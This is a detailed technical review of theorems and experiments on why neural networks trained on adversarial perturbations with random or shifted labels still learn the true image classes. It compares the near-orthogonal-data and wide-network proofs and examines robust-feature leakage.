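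Theorem 4.2 states the result for general inputs. As N and d go to infinity, the second network makes the same prediction as the first with probability at least 99.99%, unless z meets both of these conditions:

- its inner product with at least one training input is of order d, as large as that of a training input with itself
- its inner products with the remaining training inputs add up, in absolute value, to no more than order d

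For inputs such as a training input x₁ or the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃, both terms are of order d/N, and which is larger depends on constants. The proof bounds the image term by comparing the sum of |⟨x_n, z⟩| with the sum of ⟨x_n, z⟩²/d. The first sum grows faster unless a few very large inner products dominate both sums. Near-orthogonality limits how many inner products of that size z can have.

These exceptions occur because the second network has fitted every wrong label in its training set, and near x₁ the label it memorized for x₁ can outweigh everything else. At a typical new input, the memorized labels mostly cancel out. The theorem therefore explains how, when targets are random, a network can fit wrong labels without losing what it learns from the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues expect the exceptions to be rare in practice because test sets normally leave out near-copies of training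 images.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows the same kind of harmless memorization in ordinary learning with noisy labels. On nearly orthogonal data, the trained networks behave like a nearly uniform average of their training examples. In several settings, they fit the wrong labels and still classify new inputs well.

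The weakest point in Theorem 4.2 is probably the assumption that the terms of ⟨q, z⟩ do not cancel. The theorem requires |Σ λ_n y_n ⟨x_n, z⟩| to grow as fast as Σ λ_n |⟨x_n, z⟩|. So z must be consistently more similar to one class than to the other, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the data grow. If its similarities to the two classes were random, ⟨q, z⟩ would be smaller by a factor of about √N, and the perturbation term would lose its advantage.

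This assumption is also the only part of the proof that relies on a pattern in the data, since the boundary theorem holds for arbitrary labels. It may be reasonable for real classes. In the linear example, a new input's inner products with the training inputs average 9 in favor of the correct label and about 80 in absolute value, so roughly a ninth of the total remains after positive and negative terms cancel. But the proof assumes this consistency and doesn't derive it.

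### How large can the perturbation be?

The perturbations add the same vector, up to sign, to every input, which makes the inputs less orthogonal to one another. The boundary theorem applies to the second network only if this effect is small. Kumano and colleagues find that ε can be at most of order √(d/N). The distance from a training input to the first network's boundary is also of order √(d/N), so the constants determine whether the attack can succeed.

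Suppose the training inputs are exactly orthogonal, have equal length R, and each lie R/√N from the boundary. Take two inputs whose random targets match their true labels. After the attack, their inner product has absolute value 2εR/√N + ε². Even with γ close to 1, the condition requires this to be no more than about R²/(3N), so ε must be below 0.155 · R/√N. The perturbation therefore moves an input less than a sixth of the way to the boundary.

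In this case, the attack never changes the first network's prediction on a training input, so the second network learns entirely from failed attacks. Most attacks also failed in the linear example. But in the experiments that the theorem is meant to explain, the perturbations usually succeeded.

The limit is also far below the budgets used in practice. For a training set of 3,072 pictures of CIFAR-10's typical length, the most that could be linearly independent, ε would have to be below about 0.08, while Ilyas and colleagues used 0.5. Kumano and colleagues later called the limit "unrealistically tight" because it shrinks as the training set grows, whereas practical budgets grow in proportion to √d.

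The restriction seems to come from the method of proof, which needs near-orthogonality to derive the formula. A larger ε makes B larger and leaves the original inputs in A unchanged. If the formula held for every ε, a large enough perturbation would make the two networks agree everywhere except on the boundary. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect stronger perturbations to be harder to learn from.

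### Perturbations on random noise

Kumano and colleagues also consider a version in which the second training set contains no natural images. Each input is random noise, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, plus a perturbation computed from the first network. The target labels are random, and the number of noise inputs, M, can differ from N.

Using random noise instead of photographs removes a possible source of leakage, since a photograph of a frog with the target label "horse" might have a real horse in the background. Noise also makes the proof easier because it is independent of the test input.

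Theorem 4.3 gives the same formula as before, with noise inputs in place of the original images. Theorem 4.4 compares the formula's perturbation and noise terms for an input z of length about √d. It assumes that d > M², M ≥ N, and |⟨q, z⟩| is at least a constant. Under these assumptions, the perturbation term is at least of order d/√(MN), up to logarithmic factors, and the paper bounds the noise term by √d/M. For large d and M, the two networks agree on z with probability at least 99.99%.

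The bound on the noise term appears to be too small. The noise term is an average of M independent terms, each with a random sign and a size of about √d, so its typical size is √(d/M). To get the smaller value, the proof cites a lemma that bounds the sum of ⟨u_n, z⟩² over the noise inputs u_n by order d². Multiplying this bound by the squared coefficients, which are of order 1/d², gives a constant, but the paper writes 1/d.

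For an input chosen independently of the noise, the theorem's conclusion still holds after this correction. The perturbation term is still larger by a factor of order √(d/N), which grows because d is greater than N². However, the paper's claim that the advantage increases with M no longer holds within the theorem, because the allowed ε shrinks as M grows, which cancels the benefit of averaging over more noise. If ε is fixed, more noise inputs do help.

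Kumano and colleagues consider the assumption on |⟨q, z⟩| mild. It replaces the no-cancellation assumption of Theorem 4.2 but still excludes most inputs. For a random z of length √d, the inner product is typically of order √(N/d), which goes to zero under the theorem's other assumptions. Only inputs with a clear similarity to one side of the first network's training set satisfy the assumption.

The first network's own training inputs always qualify, so the second network classifies the whole original training set correctly without having been trained on any natural inputs (Corollary 4.5). This shows that the perturbations alone contain enough information to recover every label.

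The assumptions again allow very few examples. At d = 10,000, the requirement d > M² limits M to 99. The explicit inequality in Theorem 4.3 is stricter and already fails for three noise inputs, whatever the value of γ.

### The synthetic experiment

To test the noise theorems, Kumano and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks on artificial data. The first network trained on 1,000 uniform random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, with random labels. The second trained on up to 10,000 other noise inputs, each with a random target and a perturbation of length 0.78, compared with about 58 for the input itself. They generated the perturbations by projected gradient descent on the first network, since the exact boundary was not available. Training ran for 100,000 passes through the data to approximate infinite training time.

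The researchers then measured how often the second network gave the first network's training inputs their original labels. Those labels were arbitrary, so there was no wider pattern for either network to learn. With 10,000 noise inputs, the second network reached 99% accuracy. Networks trained on the same kind of noise without perturbations stayed close to 50%.

This experiment is far outside the conditions of the theorems. It uses 10,000 noise inputs, while Theorem 4.4 allows at most 99, and the first network's inputs have cosine similarities about 30 times larger than the boundary theorem permits. With M = 100 noise inputs, just above the limit, accuracy was only 65%.

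A simpler calculation predicts the results well. Suppose both networks are plain averages of their labeled training inputs, like the classifiers in the linear example. The second network's mean score in favor of the original label is then

√(d/N) · ε/√(ε² + d/(3M))

standard deviations above zero. This is the earlier formula, adjusted for uniform noise and for testing on the first network's training inputs. The table compares the accuracy it implies with the measured values, changing one quantity at a time from d = M = 10,000, N = 1,000 and ε = 0.78.

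| Setting | Measured accuracy | Averaging formula |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99% | 99% |
| M = 100 | 65% | 66% |
| M = 10 | 54% | 55% |
| d = 1,000 | 80% | 83% |
| d = 500 | 69% | 76% |
| d = 100 | 63% | 62% |
| N = 5,000 | 90% | 87% |
| N = 10,000 | 80% | 79% |
| ε = 0.1 | 67% | 71% |
| ε = 0.01 | 51% | 52% |

The formula is within four percentage points of every measurement except the one at d = 500. It also explains why accuracy falls as the first training set grows: each input makes up a smaller share of q, so the perturbation contains less information about any one arbitrary label. This match suggests that the mechanism in the proof, in which the original inputs average out and the perturbations add up, also works for data that is far from orthogonal. The experiment is better evidence for that mechanism than for the theorems as stated.

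### Real images, noise and a few pixels

Kumano and colleagues also ran perturbation learning on three image sets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used deep networks, which the theorems do not cover. They limited the perturbations' Euclidean length, the change to each pixel or the number of pixels changed. The table gives the second network's accuracy on clean test images after training with random targets.

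| Test set | Limit on total length: images / noise | Limit per pixel: images / noise | Limit on number of pixels: images / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% / 27.9% | 89.1% / 31.9% | 28.4% / 33.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% / 30.2% | 61.4% / 26.2% | 10.5% / 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% / 10.2% | 77.2% / 9.7% | 54.9% / 9.9% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks trained only on perturbed noise classified real images correctly at two and a half to three times the chance rate of 10%. This is good evidence that the perturbations carry class information, since the noise could not supply any. On CIFAR-10, training on perturbed noise failed completely. Using more noise inputs, up to 1.2 million, raised accuracy in several MNIST and Fashion-MNIST runs but not all.

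In these experiments, noise was much harder than natural images for the first two kinds of perturbation, although it is the easier case in the theory. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and natural images differ too much on CIFAR-10 for the network to learn features that work on both. This problem cannot arise with the linear boundary in their proof, because a fixed perturbation shifts ⟨q, x⟩ by the same amount whatever input it is added to. A deep network, however, can respond to a pattern on a noisy background and ignore it in a natural image.

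The few-pixel attack repeatedly adds the pixel with the largest gradient to the set it may change. In the theoretical version, the linear boundary makes these pixels the same for every input. The perturbation is then the vector q with every entry outside those pixels set to zero, and B compares the test input with the training inputs on those pixels alone. If k of the d entries change, the perturbation term for the paper's typical test input is of order √(dk/N), and the image term is of order d/N. Kumano and colleagues conclude that learning succeeds when k is a constant fraction of d. By these growth rates, k much larger than d/N would be enough.

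In the experiments, the attack could change up to 10 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, 35 of the 784 in a Fashion-MNIST image, and 150 in a CIFAR-10 image, with no limit on the size of each change. The CIFAR-10 limit is about 5% of the color values or 15% of the pixels, depending on which the attack counts. These perturbations are sparse, but they are not faint like those in the original experiments.

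With natural images, accuracy from few-pixel perturbations ranged from 54.9% on CIFAR-10 to chance level on Fashion-MNIST. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels may not be enough to override clothing that fills much of the image. The noise result is consistent with this, since changing the same number of pixels gave 26.2% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when the training images were noise instead of clothing.

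## How does the proof for wide networks avoid the orthogonality assumption?

The proof for nearly orthogonal data restricts the training inputs to work out whether each hidden unit is active for each input at the end of training. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, by Kumano and colleagues, instead works this out from the random starting weights. In a wide enough network, almost every hidden unit has the same state, active or inactive, for a given input before and after training. This holds for any data and allows explicit formulas for the trained network, its perturbations and the second network.

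### The setting

Both networks have one hidden layer of m units and compute

f(x) = Σ α_i φ(⟨v_i, x⟩ + a_i).

The activation φ is a leaky ReLU with slope γ for negative values, or an ordinary ReLU if γ = 0. Training changes the hidden weights v_i and the biases a_i, while the output weights α_i keep their random starting values. All starting values are Gaussian, with variance 1/d for each entry of v_i, 1 for a_i and 1/m for α_i. The second network has its own independent starting values.

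Gradient flow trains the first network for a time T_f and the second for a time T_g, and neither network has to fit its training set. The main theorems use the simplest loss from the linear example, −y · f(x), which Kumano and colleagues call the identity loss. More general versions in the appendix cover any differentiable loss that does not increase as y · f(x) increases.

There are two classes, and the targets t_n are again random. The attack takes one step of length ε along the input gradient,

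r_n = ε t_n ∇f(x_n)/‖∇f(x_n)‖,

and ε can have any value. The second network trains either on the perturbations alone, as pairs (r_n, t_n), or on the perturbed inputs, as pairs (x_n + r_n, t_n).

### Lazy training

In lazy training, each weight of a very wide network moves so little that the network behaves almost linearly in its weights. To see why this happens here, let s_i(x) be the slope of unit i's activation at x, which is 1 if the unit is active and γ if it is not. With the identity loss, the unit's weights change at the rate

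(α_i/N) Σ y_n s_i(x_n) x_n.

The output weight α_i is typically about 1/√m. If the inputs have length √d, their inner products are at most d, so training for time T changes a unit's value at any such input by at most about dT/√m. The starting value is Gaussian with a standard deviation of √2, so only units whose values start very close to zero can change sign. With d = 100, T = 1 and a million units, the change is at most about 0.1, and fewer than 6% of the units start that close to zero.

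The width condition in the theorems follows from this comparison. With the identity loss, the width m must exceed d²(T_f + T_g)², up to constants and logarithmic factors. With the logistic loss, a smaller width can be enough on data that is easy to separate, because the updates shrink once the network classifies the examples confidently.

A lazy network can still learn a lot, because the small changes in its units add up. The change in a unit's value is proportional to α_i, and the network multiplies that value by α_i to compute its score, so the change in the score contains α_i², which is positive whatever the sign of α_i. Each of the m units contributes up to about dT/m, so the score can change by up to about dT, while the untrained network's score is only around 1.

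In the lazy networks of Wang and colleagues, each unit moves by at most a constant divided by √m, so the starting weights dominate the input gradient. Kumano and colleagues instead let the movement grow with training time and dimension, so they require a larger width to keep the network lazy.

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) examines how the starting weights that remain after lazy training affect robustness, measured by the average squared length of the input gradient. It finds that in regression, even with unlimited data, lazy networks can inherit the fragility of their random initialization if its scale is wrong.

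### The perturbation as a sum of training inputs

If the slopes s_i do not change during training, the weights at time T_f are

v_i(T_f) = v_i(0) + (α_i T_f/N) Σ_k y_k s_i(x_k) x_k.

The input gradient at x_n is the sum of α_i s_i(x_n) v_i(T_f) over all units. Substituting the weights gives explicit formulas for its initialization part and its training part:

Σ_i α_i s_i(x_n) v_i(0) + (T_f/N) Σ_k y_k [Σ_i α_i² s_i(x_n) s_i(x_k)] x_k.

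The bracket is in effect an average over m random units, so in a wide network it is close to its expected value,

Φ(x_n, x_k) = E[s(x_n) s(x_k)],

where s is the slope of a unit with random starting weights. Theorem 3.3 concludes that r_n is parallel to

(T_f/N) Σ_k y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) x_k + ξ_n,

where the length of the remainder ξ_n is bounded up to logarithmic factors. With other losses, each training example also gets a coefficient that depends on how strongly it influenced training, like the c_n of the linear classifier.

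The weight Φ measures how similar two inputs are. For an ordinary ReLU, it is the probability that a random unit is active for both inputs. If the inputs have length √d, that probability is 1/2 when they are identical, 1/3 when they are orthogonal and 1/4 when they point in opposite directions. So the training inputs most similar to x_n have the most weight in its perturbation, but at most twice as much as the least similar ones.

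For photographs, the weights vary even less. Pixel values between 0 and 1 make all inner products positive, and a CIFAR-10 picture with a length of about 28 has only half the length √d. For two such pictures, Φ is between 0.40 and 0.50. The formula therefore gives nearly the same perturbation, up to sign, for every picture.

Tsilivis and Kempe had already derived a closed formula for adversarial perturbations of wide networks. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reviews this formula, which uses the neural tangent kernel. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes a wide network's output for another. The perturbation depends on the training labels, the inverse of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and the derivatives of the kernel at the attacked input. These perturbations fooled networks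 almost as well as PGD and transferred to other models. The identity loss makes the matrix inverse unnecessary because it gives every training example the same influence.

The remainder ξ_n matters because a network can learn to classify perturbations that contain no information about the data. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations by label even when they are computed from an untrained network.

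### Predicting both networks from the training data

The same substitution gives the first network's score for a test input z. Apart from smaller terms, it is T_f times

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σ_k y_k Φ(x_k, z) ⟨x_k, z⟩.

For a second network trained on the perturbations alone, r_n and t_n take the place of x_k and y_k. Each r_n contains a factor t_n, so the random targets drop out as they did in the linear example. What remains has the same sign as

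ĝ(z) = (1/N) Σ_n Φ(r_n, z) · (1/N) Σ_k y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) ⟨x_k, z⟩.

If the second network trains on perturbed inputs, Φ(x_n + r_n, z) replaces Φ(r_n, z).

Both f̂ and ĝ are weighted sums of the same N numbers, y_k⟨x_k, z⟩. f̂ gives more weight to training inputs that are similar to the test input, while ĝ gives more weight to those that are similar to the training set as a whole. Anyone with the training data can calculate f̂ without training a network, and can also calculate ĝ if they have the perturbations.

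The derivation of ĝ contains a small inaccuracy. Each perturbation is a gradient divided by its own length, but the proof factors a single length out of the sum over n. Training inputs with shorter gradients should get somewhat more weight than the proof gives them. The error doesn't change the sign of ĝ(z) if the inner sum over k has the same sign for every n.

### The three conditions

Theorem 3.4 covers training on the perturbations alone. For any fixed test input z, the two networks make the same prediction with high probability if the width condition holds and, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

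- |f̂(z)| > 1 + 1/T_f
- |ĝ(z)| > 1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N)
- f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The first two are margin conditions, which keep the smaller terms from changing the sign of either network's score. In the condition on f̂, the 1 comes from the first network's learned biases and 1/T_f comes from its random starting score. In the condition on ĝ, 1/T_f comes from the remainder in the perturbations and 1/T_g comes from the second network's starting score. The 1/√N term comes from the second network's biases, which reflect any chance imbalance between the two target labels.

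Theorem 3.5 covers training on perturbed inputs. Its margin conditions are the same as for training on perturbations alone, except that R(z)/√N replaces 1/√N, where R(z) is the root mean square of ⟨x_n, z⟩ + 1 over the training inputs. This term is the interference from the original inputs and their random labels. Since R(z) can be as large as d, learning from perturbed inputs needs more data.

The conditions show how each quantity affects learning:

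- A larger ε makes the second network's starting score and the interference less important, but has no effect on the remainder in the perturbations.
- More training examples reduce the interference and the effect of unbalanced targets.
- Longer training reduces the influence of both networks' starting weights, but it also raises the required width.
- A higher dimension helps if ε grows in proportion to √d. Kumano and colleagues argue that f̂ and ĝ then grow like d, while the thresholds for learning from perturbations alone stay constant.

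But the benefit of a higher dimension depends on the data. If the inputs are standard Gaussian noise with random labels, f̂(z) for a new input is typically about √(d/N)/3 in size. When d = N, this is 1/3, which is below the threshold of 1. The sums grow like d only if a test input is consistently more similar to one class, by an amount that also grows like d.

The freedom to choose any ε is also limited in practice. For an ordinary ReLU, Φ is at most 1/2, so |ĝ(z)| cannot exceed a quarter of the root mean square of ⟨x_n, z⟩. That root mean square is close to R(z) when the inner products are large, so with all hidden constants set to 1, Theorem 3.5 requires ε to exceed 4√(d/N). For two classes of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images, the minimum would be about 2.2, more than four times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. In the proof for nearly orthogonal data, the largest allowed perturbation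 is on the scale of √(d/N), so the two proofs cover roughly opposite ranges of perturbation size.

This minimum seems to come from loose bounds. In the linear example with d = N = 10,000, the minimum would be 4, but the second classifier reached 97.8% accuracy with perturbations of length 1.

### What the agreement condition leaves open

The theorems show that two networks have the same sign at z if f̂ and ĝ have the same sign there and the other conditions hold. They prove that these two sums correctly predict the networks' signs. Whether the sums agree in sign depends on the data and needs a separate check. The theorems therefore apply to any data distribution, but they do not imply that perturbation learning works on every distribution.

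Kumano and colleagues give a sufficient condition for agreement that is easier to interpret:

|Σ y_n⟨x_n, z⟩| / max_x Σ λ(x_n, x)|⟨x_n, z⟩| > (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The maximum is over x in the training set together with z itself. The weights Φ differ from (1 + γ)²/4 by at most λ(1 − γ²)/4, where λ lies between 0.34 and 1. If the unweighted sum in the numerator is large enough, no variation in the weights within this bound can change its sign, so f̂ and ĝ must both have that sign.

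The threshold is the largest possible deviation of Φ from its central value, divided by that central value. When γ is close to 1, the activation is almost a straight line, so all the weights are nearly equal and the threshold is close to 0. At γ = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3. It is strictest for an ordinary ReLU, where it equals 1 because Φ can range from 0 to 1/2.

An ordinary ReLU can still meet the condition because λ is usually below 1. For orthogonal inputs of length √d, λ is about 0.49, so roughly three quarters of the total similarity between z and the training inputs, measured by the sizes of the inner products, must favor the same label.

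Raw photographs are unlikely to meet the sufficient condition. Their inner products are all positive, so each training image adds support for its own class. With two equally large classes, a test image's average inner product with one class would need to be at least about three times its average with the other. Photographs of different things are usually too similar for that, partly because they are bright in many of the same places. The sums f̂ and ĝ may still agree on such data, since Φ varies much less than the condition allows for, but the condition does not prove that they do.

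The four clusters from the previous section show that the exact agreement condition can behave differently in the two theorems. Suppose the inputs near ±μ₁ are labeled positive and those near ±μ₂ negative, and both vectors have length √d. The paper does not discuss this case, but its formulas are easy to evaluate for a ReLU network and clusters of equal size.

The first network's sum f̂ is d/16 at z = μ₁ and −d/16 at z = μ₂. A wide lazy network can therefore classify this data correctly, which the linear boundary in the proof for nearly orthogonal data cannot do. To make an input look more positive, the attack moves it further along μ₁ if it is near μ₁, and in the opposite direction if it is near −μ₁. The perturbations alone therefore include both directions with both labels, so they cancel out and ĝ is zero.

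When the second network trains on perturbed inputs, it can combine each perturbation with the image that contains it. Then ĝ is d/256 at μ₁ and −d/256 at μ₂, so it agrees with f̂. The signal is weak and would need a lot of data to exceed the interference. But the example shows that a perturbation can carry class information that a network can use only together with the original input, something a linear model cannot represent.

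### How many units change sign?

Kumano and colleagues state that the width condition limits the number of units that change sign to order √m, and they use this count to bound the remainder ξ_n. The count appears too low. Training can move a unit's value by about dT/√m, so the fraction of units that start close enough to zero to change sign is also of order dT/√m, and their number can be of order dT√m. The appendix treats the distance from zero that defines these units as roughly constant, but by its own formula that distance shrinks like 1/√m.

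The formula for the first network's score still holds in a wide enough network, because a unit that changes sign has a value near zero and contributes little to the score. The input gradient is more sensitive to these changes, because a unit that changes sign adds its whole weight vector to the gradient or removes it, however small the unit's value. Each such change has a size of about 1/√m, and there can be up to dT√m of them, so their combined effect does not vanish as the network gets wider. This effect equals a term that Theorem 3.3 leaves out, which describes how the weights Φ(x_n, x_k) change as x_n moves.

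The missing term is again a weighted sum of training inputs, plus a multiple of x_n. It is small for nearly orthogonal inputs. For a ReLU network and two inputs of length √d with an inner product of d/2, the term raises the weight of x_k in the perturbation by about 16%. The perturbation still consists mostly of training inputs, so the main idea of the theorem holds. However, Φ is only approximately the right weight, and the remainder need not stay bounded as d and T_f grow. Theorems 3.4 and 3.5 use the same formula and would need the same correction.

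### Do the experiments meet the conditions?

The main experiment, described earlier, uses shifted Gaussian clouds with d = 100, m = 100 and ε = 0.01. There are 1,000 training inputs, and each network uses ordinary ReLUs and the identity loss and trains for 1,000 steps. Besides the trend with dimension, Kumano and colleagues report that making the network wide enough makes the agreement more stable.

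The appendix varies these settings one at a time and repeats the experiment with perturbed inputs, with randomly labeled Gaussian noise, and with two classes each from MNIST (the digits 1 and 2) and Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts and ankle boots). At ε = 0, a second network trained on the original inputs with random targets stays at about 50% accuracy, so any accuracy above that comes from the perturbations. The reported results are the best over several learning rates and have no error bars, which may make the agreement look somewhat more reliable than it is.

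The networks in these experiments are all far narrower than the proof requires. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the smaller of the two rates in the main experiment, correspond to a training time of about 100. For d = 100, the width would then have to be about 400 million, but the actual width is 100. For CIFAR-10, even without constants or training time, the required width would be d², or about 9.4 million, which would give the hidden layer 29 billion weights.

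The experiments also do not satisfy the margin condition on ĝ. The table compares the typical size of ĝ(z) for a new input with the size the theorem requires. These are rough calculations from the published settings, with constants and logarithmic factors set to 1.

| Experiment | Typical size of ĝ(z) | Required by the theorem | Required with the actual gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted clouds, perturbations alone (d = 100, N = 1,000, ε = 0.01) | 1.1 | 33 | 1.3 |
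| Shifted clouds, perturbed inputs (d = 5,000, N = 10,000, ε = 0.7) | 49 | 460 | 15 |
| Noise with random labels, perturbations alone (d = N = 10,000, ε = 0.1) | 0.13 | 11 | 0.02 |

The theorem replaces the length of the input gradient with an upper bound of about T_f√d, which is much too large for this data. The last column uses the length predicted by the perturbation formula and includes the weights Φ, which the theorem replaces with 1. Based on these numbers, the second network should learn easily in two of the three experiments. In the main experiment, the perturbations are so small that the result should depend on how evenly the random targets split between the two labels.

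The agreement condition is less of a problem in the main experiment, where a similar calculation suggests that about nine in ten new inputs meet the sufficient condition, even with an ordinary ReLU. For noise with random labels, almost none do, because no new input is consistently more similar to one class. The sums f̂ and ĝ should still agree on most of that data, because nearly every pair of inputs is almost orthogonal, which makes Φ close to 1/3.

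On MNIST, the main setting has ε = 0.14, so √d/ε is 200. A hundred steps at the larger learning rate of 0.01 give a training time of about 1, or perhaps 10 if momentum speeds up training tenfold. ĝ(z) must then reach about 200 or 22, respectively. With two classes of similar size and average inner products below 100, however, ĝ(z) cannot exceed about 12. Fashion-MNIST images fill more of the frame and have larger inner products, so they come closer to the required size.

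Kumano and colleagues conclude that a width of about 100 is enough to verify the theorems on high-dimensional Gaussian data. More accurately, the predicted agreement also occurs far outside the theorems' conditions. In the main experiment, training moves a typical unit's value by tens or hundreds from a starting value of around 1.4, so the networks are not lazy. Units with positive output weights probably end up responding to one class and those with negative weights to the other, much like the two-unit network in the proof for nearly orthogonal data. Like the synthetic experiment in the earlier paper, these results are better evidence for the averaging mechanism that the two proofs share than for the theorems as stated.

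### The two proofs compared

Both proofs cover two classes, one hidden layer, fixed output weights and gradient flow. They differ in the following assumptions.

| | Nearly orthogonal data | Wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Nearly orthogonal, before and after the attack | Any |
| Width | Any | More than about d²(T_f + T_g)² |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Biases | None | Trainable |
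| Loss | Logistic or exponential | Any differentiable loss that never rises with the score for the label |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Main attack | A step towards the linear boundary | One step along the input gradient |
| Perturbation size | At most of order √(d/N) | Any, but the margin conditions favor large ones |
| Left to check for each test input | Its similarities to the two classes do not cancel out | Both margins are large enough, and f̂ and ĝ agree |

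The wide-network proof clearly improves the treatment of the data. CIFAR-10 has too many images to be nearly orthogonal, and changing the network can't fix that. But anyone with enough memory could in principle build a wide enough network. The proof also gives explicit weights and shows how the result depends on ε, N and training time. In Kumano and colleagues' earlier work, the corresponding coefficients have known bounds but no explicit formula, and agreement follows only as N and d go to infinity.

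The wide-network proof still needs test inputs that are consistently more similar to one class than to the other. Like the earlier proof, it doesn't derive this property from a model of images.

### Deeper networks and more classes

Kumano and colleagues name the wide two-layer network as their main limitation. The networks in perturbation learning experiments are usually deeper and not especially wide. The only features in the theorems are the raw training inputs, added together pixel by pixel. Deep networks respond to higher-level features, such as shapes and textures, and attacks on them presumably exploit those features too. The theorems do not describe how a perturbation could contain these higher-level features.

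No extension of either proof to deep networks or to more than two classes seems to have appeared by December 2026. Extending the wide-network proof to deeper networks might not help much in explaining higher-level features, because very wide networks of any depth can also train lazily. For fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights, the neural tangent kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, so its gradient with respect to one input is a combination of the two inputs. The part of the perturbation that comes from training would therefore still be a weighted sum of raw images. A theory of higher-level features would probably have to let the hidden layers change substantially during training.

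With more than two classes, an attack can also affect classes other than the original and the target. In an example from *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attack made a vision transformer, a type of deep image network, classify a truck as a car. The attack also suppressed the class "horse" and amplified "ship". These side effects followed from overlaps between the directions that represent the classes inside the network, and attacks on networks with less overlap mostly changed only the original and target classes. The overlaps were similar across training runs, which suggests that they come from visual features the classes share. Both of Kumano and colleagues' proofs use a single score for two classes, so they cannot represent such side effects.

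## Do the proofs cover labels that are systematically wrong?

The main agreement theorems in both papers by Kumano and colleagues assume that each target is chosen at random, so the visible content of the images averages out as the training set grows. With shifted targets, the visible content is consistently associated with the wrong class, however much data there is. Second networks still learned the true classes from the shifted-target set, though less well. A full theory has to cover this case, but neither proof does. For the networks the proofs describe, training on small perturbations with systematically wrong labels should usually produce a second network that is wrong almost everywhere.

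### Leakage in the random-target set

The shifted-target set is also the stronger test because it rules out an alternative explanation. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) suggested that the second network might be learning from faint robust features the attack added to the images, rather than from non-robust ones.

The original researchers agreed in their reply to Goh that this could happen and gave an example. Suppose a feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can change it by at most 0.1. No attack can change its sign, so it is robust. Random labels have no correlation with this feature before the attack. If the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each target label, cats labeled "cat" have a value of 1.1 and cats labeled "dog" 0.9, while dogs labeled "cat" have −0.9 and dogs labeled "dog" −1.1. With "cat" as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average product of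 feature and label is then 0.1. A classifier that learns this weak correlation will classify clean cats and dogs perfectly.

If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average product after the same attack is −0.9. A network that learns from this feature learns the wrong labels, and no allowed attack can prevent that. So if a second network does well after training on shifted targets, it must have used something other than robust features.

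The earlier linear example with random targets depends entirely on leakage. Its classes differ by a vector μ of length 3, which a perturbation of length 1 cannot reverse, so μ is a robust feature. Similarly, the perturbations in the proof for nearly orthogonal data are too short to move any training input across the first network's boundary. Success with random targets therefore doesn't require non-robust features, even in theory.

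Goh measured how much a classifier could learn from leakage alone. The method starts with a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to be robust, whose ten outputs, one weighted sum of pixels per class, serve as the features. Because they are linear, their robustness can be calculated exactly. Goh used two criteria:

- For at least one class, the feature's correlation with the label does not become negative under any perturbation of length up to 0.25.
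- The feature comes from a model whose predictions stay the same within that distance for at least 80% of test images.

Goh then trained a new linear classifier on these ten features alone, using the relabeled training sets, and tested it on clean images. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets and 6.81% with shifted targets.

Goh compares these figures with 88% and 44% for the full networks. The 44% matches the original CIFAR-10 result of 43.7%, but the original result for random targets was 63.3%. The 88% may have been taken by mistake from Restricted ImageNet, for which Ilyas and colleagues reported 87.9%. The robust features account for about a sixth of the full network's gain over the 10% expected by chance if its accuracy is 88%, and about a quarter if it is 63.3%.

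Goh describes 23.5% as a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might give a higher figure. It is a bound on what a classifier can learn from robust features, but the original second network may have used them less. Also, the robustness criteria cover perturbations of length 0.25, while the attack used 0.5, so some of these features might not be robust to the attack.

Goh's 23.5% is close to the 25.2% from the random-target control with an adversarially trained first network.

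The 6.81% accuracy is below chance, as expected if the model learns to associate robust features with the wrong labels. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy when the targets are shifted. The original researchers replied that leakage did not affect their main thesis.

### Flipped labels in the linear example

With two classes, shifting the labels means flipping them, so every target is t_n = −y_n. In the linear example, the first classifier w is the average of y_n x_n, and each perturbation is ε t_n w/|w|. The second classifier is the average of t_n times the perturbed input:

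v = −w + ε w/|w| = (ε − |w|) · w/|w|.

The original images contribute −w, with no cancellation. On every input, the second classifier gives the opposite answer to the first if ε is less than |w| and the same answer if ε is greater than |w|.

The length |w| is also the average distance from the training inputs to the first classifier's boundary, counting distances as negative for inputs on the wrong side. The perturbation must therefore be long enough to move an average training input across the boundary. With 1,000 training examples, |w| is about 4.36.

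| Perturbation length ε | Second classifier, random targets | Second classifier, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 98% |

Enough data makes up for a small ε when targets are random, but more data helps very little when labels are flipped, because |w| never falls much below |μ| = 3.

The success at ε = 5 is also less surprising because only one direction distinguishes the classes in this example, and the attack has moved the average input to the other class's side. Most of the new labels therefore correctly describe the perturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a perturbed image of a frog still looks like a frog, even though it is labeled as a different class.

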